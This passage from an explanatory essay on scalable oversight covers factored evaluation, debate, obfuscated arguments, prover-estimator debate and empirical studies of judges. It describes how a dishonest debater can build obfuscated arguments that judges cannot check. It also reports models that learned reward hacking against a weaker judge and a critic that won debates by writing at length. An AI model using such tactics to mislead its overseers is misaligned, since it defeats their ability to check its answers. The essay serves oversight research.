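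At depth 0, the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal. At depth 2, the argument included subclaims, and judges checked in separate steps whether the quotations supported a subclaim and whether the subclaims supported the main claim. These arguments had about four steps on average. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step did.

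| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so the arguments helped a little. The results at depths 1 and 2 are too close to show that dividing the argument further was useful. The figures also make the method look better than it was, because Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data. With another setting at depth 2, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones out of 49. The experts were Ought employees who had picked claims to suit small trees.

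When every step must pass, longer sound arguments are more likely to be rejected. If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, a sound argument with four steps passes 66 per cent of the time, and one with 50 steps about 0.5 per cent. Ought hoped to reach much deeper trees, which would need far more consistent judges, but in this experiment people who saw the same step often disagreed widely.

Some mistakes came directly from missing context, such as the false claim that a film features high-school activists. The quoted phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats" could describe teenagers. The rest of the review showed that the characters were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the second expert could not find a short quotation that made this clear. A paraphrase such as "One of them has finished college" would have been short enough, but the rules allowed only quotations from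 the review. Ought proposed lifting this restriction but had not yet tested the change.

Judges also failed to notice what an argument left out. In another case, the reviewer was glad that a film banned in China was reaching audiences elsewhere. The expert claimed that the reviewer was glad its political statement was spreading, when he actually admired its artistic treatment of history. Each subclaim looked relevant, and no quotation could show that the link between them was missing. Ought found that overlooked gaps contributed to eight of the nine false claims the judges accepted. The steps were also too complex in eight of the nine, which suggests that smaller steps might have helped.

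Language models also judge answers less accurately when they can't see the source. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a frontier model that saw only the answers did worse than a mid-tier model that also saw the text they were based on. Models without the source marked 73 to 80 per cent of the text in error-free answers as wrong, compared with 25 to 57 per cent for models with it. The benefit of seeing the source was small for dialogue and for summaries of long documents. But an answer can be consistent with itself and still contradict its source, and reading the answer alone, however carefully, won't reveal the contradiction.

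### One false step in a thousand

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is a way to choose which steps a judge should see. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge decides between them. In the recursive version, one debater divides an argument into parts and the other picks a part to challenge. They repeat this until the disputed part is small enough to judge. If each round halves the argument, 20 rounds are enough to narrow a million steps to one.

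This works if the honest debater knows where the other's argument goes wrong. In experiments with human debaters and physics problems, Barnes and Christiano found that the honest debater often doesn't know (*Debate update*, 2020). A dishonest debater can build an *obfuscated argument*, in which both sides know that the conclusion is false but neither can locate the mistake.

They give a recipe for doing this in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, and exactly one of them is false, but nobody knows which. A variant of this move splits each claim again, turning a true claim into two true ones and a false claim into one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false.

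If one of roughly 1,000 such steps is false, a judge who checks a single step at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it, and needs to check about 950 to have a 95 per cent chance. With 10 false steps, about 260 checks are enough, and with 100, about 30. Random checks therefore work for arguments that fail only if they contain many mistakes, but not for arguments that a single mistake can ruin.

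The honest debater can reply only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument of the same length, so the judge can't tell which argument is honest without checking nearly everything. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such dishonest arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. Honest arguments were no shorter. Two of their examples had more than 20 steps each, although much of the argument was still missing.

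Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can name a suitable number X and say that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which would be close to being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust a proof that depends on a famously hard problem, whereas the physics arguments contained nothing comparable to warn the judge.

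Physicists may still suspect an argument because it makes a simple problem messy. But as Barnes explained in the discussion, that suspicion comes from solving many problems, and a debater may be unable to justify it to a judge. She and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. Tacit judgement therefore causes the same difficulty in checking an answer as in finding one.

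This problem gets worse as arguments get longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's reasoning may be short in the system's own terms but far too long to write out in steps that people can judge. If the length of the human version grew as the cube of the original's, 1,000 steps would become a billion. People could check any step of such an argument, but checking all of them would take too much work. Debate was meant to provide a shortcut, which obfuscation undermines.

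### Betting on where the mistake lies

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which nobody has to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. The debaters are Alice, the *prover*, who defends an answer, and Bob, the *estimator*, who only states probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely the claim at issue is to be true.
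2. Alice says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then divides the claim into a few subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, both separately and in combination.
4. Bob's new estimates imply a probability for the claim that Alice divided. If she said that his earlier estimate was too high or too low, she gains points when the new probability differs from it in the direction she predicted, and loses points when it differs in the opposite direction.
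5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and they repeat the process with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides a small claim directly. Alice's points then depend on how far Bob's estimate was from the judge's answer and whether she predicted the direction.

Suppose Alice uses the recipe from formal logic. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but not where the mistake is. He gives each of the first two subclaims a 50 per cent chance of being true and says that exactly one is false. Whichever Alice picks, he gives each of its two parts a 75 per cent chance. This rises to 87.5 per cent in the next round and 99.9 per cent after ten rounds. At every stage his new estimates are consistent with the previous one. If the judge finds the last claim true, Bob's estimate was off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice gains almost nothing.

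Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her gains from dishonesty close to zero with limited extra computation. Their bound on Bob's work grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim per round, so Alice must split claims into only a few parts at a time. The proof uses the true answers to construct Bob, so developers would have to find him through training.

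Bob could use the same caution against an honest Alice. Suppose her conclusion depends on 1,000 subclaims, all true. Bob gives each a 99.9 per cent chance but says that one of them is false, so the conclusion fails. On any subclaim she picks, Alice can show only that he was wrong by 0.1 points. The theorem therefore guarantees that an honest Alice does well only if her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε:

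P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

In the example with 1,000 subclaims, changing each subclaim with probability 0.001 is enough to make the conclusion certain to fail, so ρ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

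Stability also determines how many debates developers need. With d rounds, they need on the order of ρᵈ debates before honesty gives a noticeable advantage. If each claim depends on two parts that must both be true, ρ is 2, and ten rounds require about 1,000 debates, as many as there are steps to check. If five of six supporting findings would have to be wrong to overturn each claim, ρ is 1.2, and ten rounds require about six debates.

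The condition excludes arguments in which every step matters, such as mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for those and reserving this kind of debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. A plan that fails if any one of its stages fails may suit neither method, because it is unstable and has no formal proof. An honest Alice with only an unstable argument can lose even though she is right. That is the safer kind of error, but people would lose some correct answers.

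She must also be able to answer every subclaim she raises, so the method does not help an expert whose intuition goes beyond any argument they can give. Three later co-authors found an error in the first version of the main theorem and corrected it by redefining stability.

### Debates about a text the judge has not read

Long texts are a practical way to test debate, because a debater who has read a story knows more than a judge who hasn't. Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long passages. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a passage write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole passage. Parrish and colleagues then added a round of counter-arguments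 in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but this did not help judges either.

Later experiments were more successful. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues tested debates between people against *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). After these debates, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time and model judges 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent without any help.

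The debates were now longer, the debaters were stronger, and the judges depended on them for evidence from the text. The comparison had also changed. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who would otherwise work alone, whereas Michael and colleagues asked whether two advisers are better than one who may be lying. No single experiment shows which change mattered most, but access to evidence seems to have mattered a great deal. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore came from debaters finding the right quotations, which a tree with pointers could also do.

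More recent experiments mostly test whether debate corrects people's beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views on COVID-19 judged claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent after debates and fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent after consultancy.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments on unfamiliar science and technology with 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate, while consultancy made no significant difference. This is a real improvement, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, 53 of whom ended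 up right, and 92 people tossing coins would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Combining several people's separate verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent, and letting judges discuss the question afterwards added nothing.

Results with model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though the fall was not statistically significant. A study by Elasky and colleagues may explain part of this difference. It tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems where the judge could see everything, and the critic helped in three. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. For example,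 a critic might name an input on which a program fails, so that the judge can check that one case instead of assessing the whole program.

Judges can also be swayed by things unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people decide who was guilty in detective stories they had not read. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments with jargon, extra length, fallacies or early emphasis on a favourable point. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers used only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

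If developers reward models for convincing a judge, the models may learn to exploit such weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and did not fall as training continued. When trained on the correct answers, it reached 77.3 per cent. But in early trials the critic learned to win almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 150 words.

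These experiments are good evidence that a judge can sometimes supervise a debater who knows more. They are weaker evidence for factored evaluation, because the judges generally read the whole debate. Six speeches of 100 words fit easily into one workspace, and nobody had to combine verdicts from judges who had each seen a different part.

### Can anyone judge a whole in parts?

Agents can check some properties of a whole essay or plan without any one of them reading all of it. They can list what each section asserts and compare the lists for contradictions, or add up the costs of each stage and compare the total with the budget. When people can name what matters, as the policymakers in Denver did with police bullets, they can also rate each consideration separately and combine the ratings.

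Checking in pieces is harder when the quality lies in how the parts work together. One of the film reviews in Ought's experiment describes a decent woman named Ruth who endures a racist patient, a driver who fills the road with smoke, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. A reader can't tell much from any single sentence about whether the film is good, but Ought's researchers judged the whole paragraph positive. A judge who read the whole paragraph could easily have seen this, so a slightly larger workspace would solve the problem for this review. It might not be enough for an essay whose argument becomes convincing only over 50 pages.

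Omissions are even harder to catch, because every part of a plan can be sound while a necessary part is missing. Barnes and Christiano found a related problem in their debates, where a debater could combine true statements to give a false impression. They added a question to each round about which answer was better, given everything said in that round. This lets a judge consider the whole round, but it helps only if the judge can spot the false impression at that level of detail.

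Debate handles omissions better. A critic can say "This plan has no way to test the vaccine before winter", and a judge can check that without studying the rest of the plan. But the critic has to know the plan well enough to notice what is missing. Each judge then needs to see only a little, provided someone with a larger working context has told them where to look. This may be enough for supervision, as long as another debater has a reason to expose false or misleading criticism.

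A research direction is probably the hardest case. Its value depends partly on alternatives that nobody has written down, and experts may prefer it for reasons they can't state. Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research among the tasks that most need methods like debate, because nobody has an answer key. Without one, it is also hard to test whether debate works there. Experiments on debate have mostly used questions with known answers, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) argues that many of the field's tasks don't represent the difficult problems that will need human oversight. Researchers might have to wait years to see where a research direction led before they could tell whether judges had assessed it well.
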